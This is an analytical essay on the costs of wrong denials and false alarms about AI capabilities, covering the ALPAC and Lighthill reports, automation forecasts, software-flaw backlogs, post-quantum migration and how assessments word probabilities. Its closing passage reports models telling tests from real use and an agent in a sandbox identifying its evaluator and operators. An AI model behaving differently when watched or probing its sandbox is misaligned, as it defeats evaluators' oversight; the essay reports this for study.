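Two leading computer scientists made opposite forecasts in late 2026 about P versus NP, the most famous open question in their field. The question is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. For example, a computer can quickly check even a gigantic completed sudoku, but nobody knows a quick way to solve every such puzzle. Most researchers believe that no quick way exists (P ≠ NP), but the question was still open on 3 December 2026, according to *Quanta Magazine*.

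On 25 November, after a week of new AI results in the field, Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that for the first time he could "feel in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Lance Fortnow (December 2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, agreed that P ≠ NP is probably true but saw no good approach to proving it. He stood by his old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

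The recent record favours Aaronson, since forecasters have been badly wrong about AI and mathematics, always by underestimating AI. But that record consists largely of problems AI solved. OpenAI's model made no progress on most of the problems it received in October, so its successes are weak evidence of how AI will do on one particular problem. Fortnow can also point out that researchers have proved that several broad families of methods, including most of those they know how to use, cannot settle P versus NP, so a proof needs an idea from outside them. AI may find one, but past trends are no guide to how long that will take.

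Fortnow's forecast is easier to test than Aaronson's, because a single accepted proof would show it was wrong. Aaronson gave no date, so waiting can't show that he was wrong. If both gave a probability that a proof will be accepted by the end of 2030, someone could score their forecasts against each other.

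## What have wrong denials cost, and what do false alarms cost?

If Lance Fortnow is wrong about P versus NP, he will lose little more than an argument, but when a government or research funder acts on a wrong denial, other people bear the consequences. Useful research may stop, preparations may start late, people may train for the wrong work, and officials may stop trusting their advisers. To blame a denial for any of this, a historian has to show that someone relied on it and would otherwise have acted differently. Few of the well-known cases fully meet both conditions.

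### Machine translation after 1966

The 1966 American report on machine translation made a denial that was correct at the time, but it is also the standard example of a denial that killed research. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded work on translating Russian by computer for about a decade. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as producing useful text with no human translating or editing, and found that nobody had translated general scientific text by that standard.

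The committee had good evidence. In one set of tests, people who read physics papers in raw machine translation were 21 per cent slower than people who read a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Human editors could improve the output, but the Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 from outside translators. There was also no shortage of translators. About 500 had registered for work at the Washington employment office, which had no requests for a full-time one.

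The report's wording grew stronger as it went on. On page 19 the committee wrote that no machine translation was "in immediate prospect", and on page 32 that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. Between those pages, it admitted that machine translation could arrive suddenly, though it thought this very unlikely. It also printed the view of Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT and was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be practical, but thought the date was "anybody's guess".

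ALPAC wanted research on computers and language to continue. Reviewers at the Academy worried that readers would conclude the opposite, so the published report opens with an estimate by the chairman, John Pierce, that such research needed $2.5 million to $3 million a year. The government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects in ten years, or $2 million a year. The committee was therefore asking for more than the government had been spending, but for basic science rather than translation.

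According to Hutchins (1996), the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some 20 years and persuaded the public and other scientists that the goal was hopeless. But he also thought people can exaggerate its effect, because several projects had already ended and others carried on.

| American project | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| University of Washington | Ended in 1962 |
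| University of Michigan | Ended in 1962 |
| Georgetown University | Received no funding after 1963 |
| Harvard University | Ended in 1964 |
| Wayne State University | Continued until 1972 |
| University of Texas | Continued until 1975, and resumed in 1978 with money from Siemens |

Judging by the dates, the report seems to have hastened a decline that had already begun. Two of the committee's members had worked on machine translation and given it up in disappointment.

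With hindsight, Hutchins agreed with the committee that the translations were poor and that translators needed better computer tools. He criticised the committee for considering only the American government's need to read Russian, when businesses were starting to trade in many languages. He also thought it unfair to compare a 1954 demonstration that used a few carefully chosen sentences with systems, some of them experimental, that worked on unprepared text.

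The report probably did cost the field much of its government funding, but what the world lost as a result is much less clear. The methods that eventually worked needed far more text and computing power than anyone had in 1966, so 20 more years of funding might have produced good machine translation many years earlier or hardly any earlier.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, commissioned a similar review a few years later. It chose Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field. He wrote his survey in 1972 after two months of reading and discussion. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains the survey and replies from four other scientists.

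Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He supported two of them, practical automation and the use of computers to study the brain, although both had achieved less than researchers had hoped. He directed most of his criticism at the third, the research meant to connect the other two, which he called "Building Robots". It included programs that played games, solved puzzles or held conversations about toy blocks.

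Lighthill's chief technical argument was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten choices at each step, it must consider 100,000 plans of five steps and 10 billion plans of ten steps. Faster computers help little against growth like this. He observed that programs succeeded only when people gave them detailed knowledge of a particular problem, and he doubted that anyone could build a general-purpose program.

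| Lighthill's judgement in 1972 | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Recognising handwriting "appears completely out of reach" | By the late 1990s banks were using systems, developed partly by Yann LeCun, that read handwritten cheques |
| Computers can recognise speech only with a very limited vocabulary | Dictation software for continuous speech went on sale in 1997 |
| Chess masters easily beat the best programs | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
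| It is unrealistic to expect general systems that learn and manage a large body of knowledge before 2000 | None appeared by then |

All four judgements were reasonable descriptions of 1972, and the last was a forecast that came true. The first was the riskiest because "out of reach" doesn't specify how long the limit will last.

Lighthill relied on the 1966 American report in assessing machine translation, and wrote that no later development had undermined its conclusion. But American agencies had largely stopped funding the research by then, so there would have been little progress whether or not the problem was solvable. When a denial leads funders to withdraw, the resulting lack of progress can later seem to confirm it.

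The report severely damaged British AI research, according to people who worked in it. In *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, Howe (2007) described a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics that lasted a decade. He led Edinburgh's AI department for most of that time, and by 1979 it had only four academic staff (Williams, 2024). Bushell (2025), the Royal Society's archivist, concluded in the history *Brain boxes* that British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly because of the report.

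Alan Bundy, who joined Edinburgh in 1971, went further. In the summary of a talk, *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Bundy, 2019), he blamed the report for drastic cuts in AI funding across the world. Howe thought American academics lost less confidence than British ones. Both men saw the effects firsthand, but their university had more to lose from the report than almost any other, and neither compared what happened with what would have happened without it.

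Some of the damage had other causes. Edinburgh's leading AI researchers had been quarrelling over what the field was for, and one of them left in 1970. Howe wrote that the Council commissioned the review because it had heard about these disputes. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used archives to show that the Council had also steered Lighthill early on, although the report appeared to be independent. If the Council already had doubts, it might have cut the funding anyway and used the report to justify the decision.

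Agar also found that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. His case against the middle category was therefore partly a view about what science is for, which no test of a 1972 computer could have settled. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, disagreed in his reply. He argued that basic AI research had a clear aim of its own, to discover the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, and that the other two kinds of work could hardly flourish without it.

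British research shrank but did not stop. During the decade of low funding, David Warren developed Edinburgh Prolog, a programming language that strongly influenced a large Japanese computing project of the 1980s. Funding returned in 1983 with the government's Alvey Programme, and Edinburgh's AI department grew from 4 academic staff to 15. Howe attributed the recovery largely to expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to a narrow task. Lighthill had expected this kind of work to succeed.

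### Training for the wrong work

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were exposed to automation. They and other researchers first judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on those judgments and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations, based on nine features such as how much originality, persuasion or manual dexterity the work required.

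Frey and Osborne chose these features because they expected computers to struggle with them. They explained in the Oxford Martin School's *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI* that they had assumed people would keep an advantage in creativity, complex social interaction and work in unpredictable surroundings. A job that called for originality was therefore likely to be rated safe. They applied this assumption to hundreds of occupations, but their calculation could not show whether it was true.

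Governments used the results. In December 2016 the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* drew on them to report that automation would put pressure on 83 per cent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, but only 4 per cent of those paying over $40. It also cited OECD researchers' far lower estimate that 9 per cent of jobs were at risk. One of its main recommendations was to educate and train Americans for the jobs of the future. A reader could easily have concluded that a well-paid creative or professional career was a safe choice.

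In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne (2023) reconsidered their original paper ten years after it appeared. They pointed out that it had listed fashion modelling among the jobs at risk, and that a few years later companies were generating digital models in large numbers. They wrote that they had "firmly believed" creative and social tasks would resist automation unless there were major unforeseen leaps. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, Frey said that AI would keep surprising people, but that without major breakthroughs the same obstacles would still limit automation for the foreseeable future.

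The exception for breakthroughs was honest, but it makes the forecast hard to check. If AI does well at creative work, critics can say the forecast failed, and defenders can say a breakthrough has occurred. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 have weakened the assumption about creativity, at least in that field. The forecast about jobs has held up better, because AI had not had large effects on total employment by 2026.

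Nobody can establish from the forecasts alone that students chose illustration or copywriting because experts said creative work was safe. Researchers would have to compare the choices of students who heard that advice with those of similar students who didn't, and then follow both groups into work. Of the four kinds of harm, this one has the weakest evidence.

False alarms could also misdirect professional training. If medical schools had followed Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, hospitals would now be short of them.

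### Starting too late

The harm from a wrong denial depends heavily on lead time, the time a defence takes to put in place once someone decides on it. Suppose an official doubts a threat until a warning comes two months before it arrives. The doubt does no harm if the defence takes one month, but it leaves people exposed for four years and ten months if the defence takes five years.

To repair software, someone has to find a flaw, confirm that it is real, write a repair, test it and persuade users to install it. AI has sped up some of these steps more than others. By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026).

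Attackers exploited about 1.4 per cent of the flaws, a share that had hardly changed. If that share stays the same while the number of flaws doubles, attackers exploit twice as many. Defenders also have to sort through all 100,000 flaws to find the 1,400 or so that matter most.

Large companies can respond quickly. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, according to Krebs on Security in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). Much other software depends on a few volunteers. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws found by its AI, including those from the programme that gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Infosecurity Magazine in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed that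 month and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

Finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Only about 4 per cent of the flaws in that count had been fixed. If the 217 repairs took the seven months since the programme began in April, the rest would take about 13 years at the same pace. The actual time should be shorter, because many reports were recent and some maintainers may have made repairs that are not yet in the ledger.

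Nothing shows that the British government's 2023 judgement that AI was weak at finding flaws caused this backlog. Official advice to install updates applied whether a person or a machine had found the flaw, and a better forecast would not by itself have provided more maintainers. It might have led someone to fund them earlier, but that is speculation.

Encryption takes even longer to replace. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today, so governments have been preparing "post-quantum" methods that should resist one. The American standards agency, NIST, asked for proposals in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. In 2025 the NCSC advised British organisations to complete the change by 2035, nearly 20 years after NIST's request.

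The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple rule for deciding when to start. Suppose that data must stay secret for *x* years, the change to new encryption will take *y* years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in *z* years. An organisation is already late if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

If a hospital must keep records secret for 20 years and needs five years to change its systems, it is already late to start unless the old encryption will last at least 25 years. Attackers can copy encrypted records now and read them when the encryption fails.

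On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that AI may have made *z* smaller for some systems. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They did not name the methods affected and said there was no immediate threat to the public, but both brought forward their own move to post-quantum encryption to the first half of 2027.

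Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change. Britain's cyber agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026).

Governments had set their timetables with quantum computers in mind, so a denial about AI did not cause this late start. The case is better evidence for the value of starting early. The new American standards exist because NIST began work on them long before anyone could build the quantum computers they guard against. The companies said that the weaknesses do not affect these standards, so the early work has also turned out to be useful against a different threat.

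### What false alarms cost

Exaggerated promises helped cause the losses of 1966 and 1973. The 1954 demonstration of machine translation produced readable sentences because its designers had chosen them in advance. ALPAC called such early results "deceptively encouraging". These results attracted money for a goal that nobody could yet reach. When the systems failed on ordinary text, the whole field was discredited.

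Lighthill gave a similar reason for his distrust. Respected scientists had written to him predicting an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines that might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to compare such claims with the results of earlier ones. Because Lighthill explained his reasoning in print, this is good evidence that experts can lose their funders' trust by raising false alarms.

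There is less evidence that denials reduce trust in advisers. Bowman's claim that underclaiming damages researchers' credibility is plausible, but it would be hard to show that an official ignored a particular warning for this reason.

Officials can also lose trust too quickly. Suppose an adviser gives five independent warnings and correctly says that each has a 20 per cent chance of coming true. There is a 33 per cent chance that none of them will (0.8⁵), in which case an official who stopped listening after five misses would be dismissing an adviser whose estimates were right. Officials can guard against this only if advisers give probabilities and someone compares them with what happens.

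A mistaken warning can also lead to rules against harms that never occur. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the full model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and the model did little harm. Researchers had to wait for access, but the loss was small because the restriction was temporary and applied to one model.

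A law is harder to withdraw. Companies have to pay for lawyers, tests and paperwork whether or not the danger is real, and a small company has fewer sales to cover the expense. Bommasani and colleagues warned in California's expert report that early choices about technology and policy can shape a field for a long time. They meant this mainly as a reason to consider safety early, but a badly aimed rule can last as long as a good one. They recommended that lawmakers provide ways to update the thresholds that decide whom a rule covers, and to replace the metric a threshold uses if it stops working.

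The House of Lords committee and the Carnegie Endowment's O'Shaughnessy also raised the concern that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one version of this concern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Participants who were shown headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

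The result weakens the claim that the public can only worry about one thing at a time. It is weaker evidence about governments, where a team that spends a month on one problem cannot spend the same month on another. To find out whether work on catastrophic risk displaces other work, someone would have to compare budgets and staff time before and after governments became interested in it.

### The evidence dilemma

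Officials usually have to choose between these two kinds of error before the facts are clear. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 called this the "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early on weak evidence may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if governments wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance may leave society unprepared or without time for a defence to work.

The dilemma is worst when preparation takes a long time and the warning is likely to be short, as with encryption. It is mild when a government can act quickly or easily reverse its actions. Better evidence also makes the dilemma easier to manage. Bommasani and colleagues argued that policymakers should use modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and tests in which experts try to make a system fail, as well as evidence of harms that have already occurred. They also recommended policies that produce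 evidence, such as requiring companies to publish safety information and setting up a system for reporting harm after a model's release.

These measures have drawbacks, but they are useful whether or not a danger is real. Reports of near misses may reveal a real danger sooner, and years of reports with nothing alarming in them are a better reason to relax than a confident statement that AI could never do such a thing.

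### Counting only the risk that AI adds

One way to avoid false alarms is to assess AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, argues for this approach to models that anyone can download. If a model gives dangerous instructions that are easy to find with a search engine, a rule against the model will impose costs and prevent little harm. Kapoor and colleagues found that most research on misuse had not made this comparison. RAND and OpenAI did make it in their 2024 experiments on biological weapons, but both experiments were too small to rule out a worrying effect.

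How much risk a model appears to add depends on what testers compare it with. Comparing it with the internet measures everything that AI has added so far, while comparing it with the previous model measures only the latest step. Suppose that each of ten successive models raises the chance of a successful attack by 7 per cent compared with the one before. An official who approved each model because it added little to the last would approve all ten, although together they almost double the risk (1.07¹⁰ = 1.97).

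Marginal risk also depends on defences, which change over time. An AI system that finds software flaws adds less risk if maintainers can use it to fix the flaws before attackers exploit them. Anthropic's ledger still lists 4,866 reported flaws awaiting repair, so such a system is more dangerous than it would be if repairs kept up.

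## How should an assessment word what AI cannot yet do?

Most of the statements that misled readers left out something their authors knew or could have found out. California's experts repeated a limit on "current" models without saying when anyone had last checked it. The Lords' summary dropped the time limits on the committee's forecast. The NCSC warned of technical surprises but did not say which ones would change its view of automated attacks.

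A statement that avoids these faults has five parts:

1. the systems it covers and the date of the evidence
2. the best result so far and the elicitation that produced it
3. the probability that a system will do the task by a stated date
4. indicators, meaning results named in advance that would show that AI is overcoming the limit
5. the date on which the authors will review the statement

The systems, the date and the best result are a record that stays true whatever happens later. For example, it is still true that frontier models scored 0.26 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, although one scored 99.9 per cent in September. The probability is a forecast, and readers can use the indicators and review date to decide when to stop relying on it.

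Authors can base the review date on how fast AI is improving. In mid-2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. At that rate, task length would grow about fifteenfold between May 2025 and the end of 2027, so a forecast for that period needs a review after eight months rather than at the end.

### What readers understand by "unlikely"

In March 1951 American intelligence officials warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the phrase, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a senior State Department official asked him what odds it meant. Kent said about 65 per cent, which startled the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording,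 and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

Kent drew up a table that matched words to odds, in which "unlikely" meant roughly a one-in-four chance. But he warned that when the matter is important, a writer who calls a 30 per cent danger "unlikely" will probably convey "a much more negative attitude than you intend". The NCSC's forecast of automated attacks, for example, used "unlikely" for a 25 to 35 per cent chance.

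American intelligence agencies eventually adopted a table like Kent's. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, set it out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, had already set out its own scale in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

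| Directive 203 | Probability | IPCC | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

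An American analyst would call a danger with a 40 per cent chance "unlikely", but a British analyst or a climate scientist would not. Only the climate scientist could also use the word for a danger with a 2 per cent chance, because the IPCC's probability bands overlap.

Printing a table does not help readers much. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from American intelligence reports, asked what range of probabilities the writers meant, and measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, if a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 per cent, the overlap with the official 5 to 20 per cent was 10 points out of a total span of 19, or 53 per cent.

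| How readers could see the official range | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% |
| By clicking a link to the table | 39% |
| By holding the mouse over the word | 40% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% |

Fewer than half of the people with a link clicked it, and those who did looked up only two of the eight phrases on average. Of the four phrases tested, readers understood "unlikely" worst. Their best guesses at its meaning varied much more than those for "likely".

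Earlier experiments with the IPCC's wording, which Wintle and colleagues summarise, gave a similar result. Without a table, 21 per cent of readers' best guesses fell in the intended range, compared with 19 per cent with a table and 30 per cent with numbers in brackets. The overlapping bands may explain why even the highest figure is low.

Most of the 924 volunteers were Australian, and presumably few read intelligence reports for work, so officials may do better. But the remedy takes little effort. The NCSC prints its yardstick at the front of each assessment, and it could add "(25–35%)" wherever it writes "unlikely".

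### Likelihood and confidence

Readers cannot tell from a probability how good the evidence behind it is. Directive 203 also lets analysts state their confidence, but not in the same sentence as a probability, since readers confuse the two. A 2019 paper from the American government's National Intelligence University found that the rule had not ended the confusion. Agencies still disagreed about what confidence measured, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

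Some combinations of probability and confidence also make little sense. NIU's example was a low-confidence forecast that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow. If the evidence is that weak, it is hard to see why the invasion would be almost certain. A low-confidence forecast that AI is "highly unlikely" to do something has the same problem, unless the analyst has a separate reason to think the event rare. Without such a reason, it is usually more honest to give a less extreme probability.

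The climate panel's approach to confidence is more useful for AI. Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors to rate how much good evidence there is (limited, medium or robust) and how far experts agree (low, medium or high). Where both are weak, authors report only the two ratings, without a confidence level or a probability.

Rating evidence and agreement separately, as the IPCC does, would have improved several statements about AI. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 said that "most experts agree" on a list of things AI could not do, but this describes only agreement, not evidence. Bengio's note in the same report said that many experts had thought ARC-AGI out of reach. Under the IPCC's scheme, the report might have had to describe that view as "limited evidence, high agreement". A minister could then have seen that the experts agreed but had little evidence.

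The IPCC guidance also warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates stay too close to earlier ones. It suggested that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts, which would have exposed the disagreement on Kent's board. Directive 203 addresses the reliance on earlier estimates by requiring analysts to say whether a judgement has changed since the last assessment, and why. British officials used "unlikely" for automated hacking in both 2023 and 2025. With such an explanation, readers would have known whether the analysts had reassessed the risk or just kept the old word.

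### Checking a list of limits after a year

AISI came close to the five-part form in October 2025. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, found that "as of September 2025" AI lacked the general abilities needed to automate mental work on a large scale. It named eight limitations and the evidence that would show progress on each. AISI's public summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), describes six of them. It also discloses that most of the experts interviewed thought bigger language models would be enough to reach human-level AI, so readers can take that view into account.

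| Limitation in 2025 | What would show progress | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks whose results are hard to check | Wins in competitions with human judges, such as essay prizes | Little sign of it. METR's staff found none of the tests that models designed useful |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer tasks completed, in software and beyond | Met for software, where models can finish about a working week's task |
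| Messy, complex environments | Better results in field tests, such as running a small business | Unclear. Models broke into a realistic practice network, but nobody was defending it |
| Reliability | Better scores on long problems and fewer false statements | Partly met. AI passed human experts on a set of long research tasks, but the best models were consistently right on only 86% of easy questions |
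| Adaptability | Models that keep learning after release, in real use | Unclear. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games as it played, which is not lasting learning |
| Original insight | More AI hypotheses that prove correct, and AI-written papers in leading journals | Met in mathematics, where outside experts verified the disproof of Erdős's conjecture |

The limit on long tasks changed fastest. In 2025 AISI wrote that people still had the advantage on tasks longer than a few hours, though this "could change soon". It calculated that AI would complete month-long tasks by 2030 if the length of task it could handle kept doubling every seven months. A working month is about two doublings from a working week, so at the same rate AI would now reach month-long tasks around January 2028.

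Most of the experts AISI interviewed saw the lack of original insight as a major shortcoming. Seven months after AISI published its summary, an AI model disproved Erdős's conjecture. An official waiting for papers in leading journals might have noticed much later, because journals are slow. The paper on AI-designed bacteriophages took 11 months to get from preprint to *Science*.

The table has two "unclear" entries partly because AISI seldom said how much progress would count. "Higher validation rates" for AI's hypotheses could mean a rise from 5 to 6 per cent or from 5 to 50. A sharper indicator would have been AI settling a question that specialists had listed as open, with outside experts confirming the answer. The list was still far more useful than a bare statement that AI cannot do most office work, because anyone can check it later.

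### Updates between editions

After o3 made the first *International AI Safety Report* partly out of date before publication, Bengio's group began to publish shorter Key Updates between editions. The first came out in October 2025, about nine months after the full report, and the second full edition followed four months later. Nine months is still a long gap, since AI mastered ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months.

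Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) began the second edition with a list of what had changed since the first, much as Directive 203 requires. They also used new scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to show several possible futures. Progress up to 2030 might slow or level off, perhaps for lack of data or energy, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. This is a clear improvement on a single list of things AI cannot do, because it prepares readers for more than one outcome. But the passage in the executive summary gives no probabilities, so a minister who reads only that far cannot tell which future to prepare for most.

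According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, compared with less than ten minutes a year earlier. This wording is a good model because it gives both the current level and the trend. A reader could work out that another threefold rise would bring agents to tasks that take about an hour and a half by February 2027.

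Progress was faster than that. METR's time horizon for 80 per cent success had reached an hour and a half by 20 April 2026. If "reliably" meant roughly that success rate, the statement needed an update within three months.

### Two sentences rewritten

The NCSC's judgement of May 2025 has two parts. It called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027", then added that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop". With the missing parts supplied, it might have read:

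> As of May 2025, we know of no AI system that has carried out a complete attack on a company network without human direction. In tests, the best models can complete some hacking tasks that take an expert about an hour, and a larger computing budget might improve their results. We judge it unlikely (25–35%) that anyone will develop a system that can carry out a complete attack against active defenders by 31 December 2027. We would raise this estimate if a model completed a 20-hour practice attack unaided, or if AI did most of the work in a real attack. We will review it in January 2026, or within a month of either event.

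The analysts could have written most of this at the time. AISI had been testing models since November 2023, and although it published its results later, the NCSC could have asked for them. The results would also have shown a steep trend. According to AISI, models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from just over 10 per cent in early 2024 to 50 per cent in 2025.

A year later, in May 2026, nothing in the original would have prompted a reader to revisit it. The forecast had not expired, and skilled people apparently still "needed" to be in the loop. Someone reading the new version would have known that both indicators had occurred. Anthropic had reported in November 2025 a spying campaign run mostly by an AI agent, and Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 20-hour practice attack in April 2026. The forecast about defended networks would still have been open, but the reader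 would have expected a higher estimate.

The National Academies' finding that no available AI tool could design a novel virus needs a different repair, because it presented a lack of demonstrations as a lack of ability. It might have read:

> As of March 2025, we found no published case of an AI tool designing a complete virus that worked in the laboratory. Models such as Evo can generate long DNA sequences, but we found no published test of whether they can design a working virus, so we cannot rule this out for simple viruses that infect bacteria. Designing viruses that infect people is much harder because the data are poor. We put the chance that an AI tool will design such a virus without a natural template by March 2027 at [__] per cent. We would reassess if a model designed any working virus, or if much better data on human viruses appeared. We will review this finding in March 2026.

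The blank is deliberate because the committee gave no probability, and nobody else can supply one on its behalf. If its members could not agree on a number, they could have followed Kent, who reserved the word "possible", with no adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate.

By March 2026, readers of the original had seen headlines about AI-designed viruses and had to decide for themselves whether the committee had been wrong. From the new version, they would have known that the bacteriophage work had answered the question the committee left open and triggered a reassessment, but had not shown that AI could design a virus that infects people.

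Hindsight helped in writing both versions, especially in choosing the 20-hour attack as an indicator. It mattered less for the virus indicator, because the committee itself had recommended watching for a model that could generate viruses.

### Will anyone read the longer version?

The new cyber statement is more than four times as long as the original, and busy readers may skip it. Whoever writes the summary will be tempted to cut it, which is how dates and probabilities disappeared from earlier reports. Kent's colleagues faced this problem with tables of highly speculative figures about foreign weapons. They printed a notice in red across the tables in case someone separated them from the written warnings.

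An AI assessment can do something similar by putting the date and the probability in its shortest sentence: "The best AI systems of May 2025 could not carry out a full attack alone, but there is about a 30 per cent chance that one will be able to by the end of 2027." Anyone who copies that sentence has to include both or visibly rewrite it. It is also less of a hedge than "unlikely", because readers can more clearly judge it against what happens.

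Analysts have their own reasons to avoid numbers. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) describes Canadian analysts who worried that numbers would look falsely precise and that managers would use them to score their work. In The Cipher Brief, a writer with experience of thousands of American assessments recalled that very few used Directive 203's framework, and argued that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. That is a fair objection to narrow ranges, but an analyst can give a wide one. Wintle and colleagues report that one Canadian intelligence unit gave numbers from 2004 to 2011 and that its members got used to them.

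Analysts may also gain more credibility from words than from numbers. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked 258 people to imagine acting on a financial adviser's forecast about a share. The adviser told about half of them that the share either was "unlikely" to rise substantially or had "about a 20% chance" of doing so. These people found the adviser who gave the number more credible when the share rose, but the one who said "unlikely" more credible when it fell. The choice between words and numbers made no significant difference for the rest, who read "likely" or "about a 70% chance".

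If the 20 per cent estimate is right, the share will not rise in four cases out of five, so "unlikely" will usually be better for the adviser's reputation. In the fifth case, readers who took "unlikely" as advice not to prepare will be unprepared. Collins and Mandel recommended separating forecasts from advice, using numbers for the forecast and reasoned argument for the advice. Assessors could then say that a 30 per cent chance of automated attacks is a good reason to prepare, or explain why it is not.

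### Choosing indicators

A badly chosen indicator can be worse than none, because officials watching it may feel safe. The National Academies' committee described data as the leading indicator for virus design, but the first success relied largely on data that already existed. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* listed AI's "limited ability to execute complex operational tasks autonomously" in fields such as hacking. It chose performance on security tests "as assessed by appropriate agencies" as the indicator, but didn't specify what level would count as a change. The same month, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had taken over an entire practice network.

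A good indicator is much more likely to appear when the capability is coming than when it is not. Suppose officials put the chance of automated attacks at 30 per cent. If a result would appear 80 per cent of the time when such attacks are coming and 20 per cent of the time when they are not, seeing it should raise their estimate to 63 per cent. If the figures are 60 and 50 per cent, seeing the result should raise their estimate only to 34 per cent, so the indicator is hardly worth watching.

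Developers can also train their models on a test that officials have named, as OpenAI did with ARC-AGI's practice problems, so the score may rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure. It helps to name several indicators of different kinds, such as a test result and a real incident, and to keep the review date even if none of them occurs. Directive 203 also requires analysts to state the assumptions their judgement depends on and what follows if those are wrong, which helps readers notice a surprise that no indicator covered.

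### Models that recognise a test

All of this relies on test results, which are becoming harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues reported that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities "could go undetected" before release. AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

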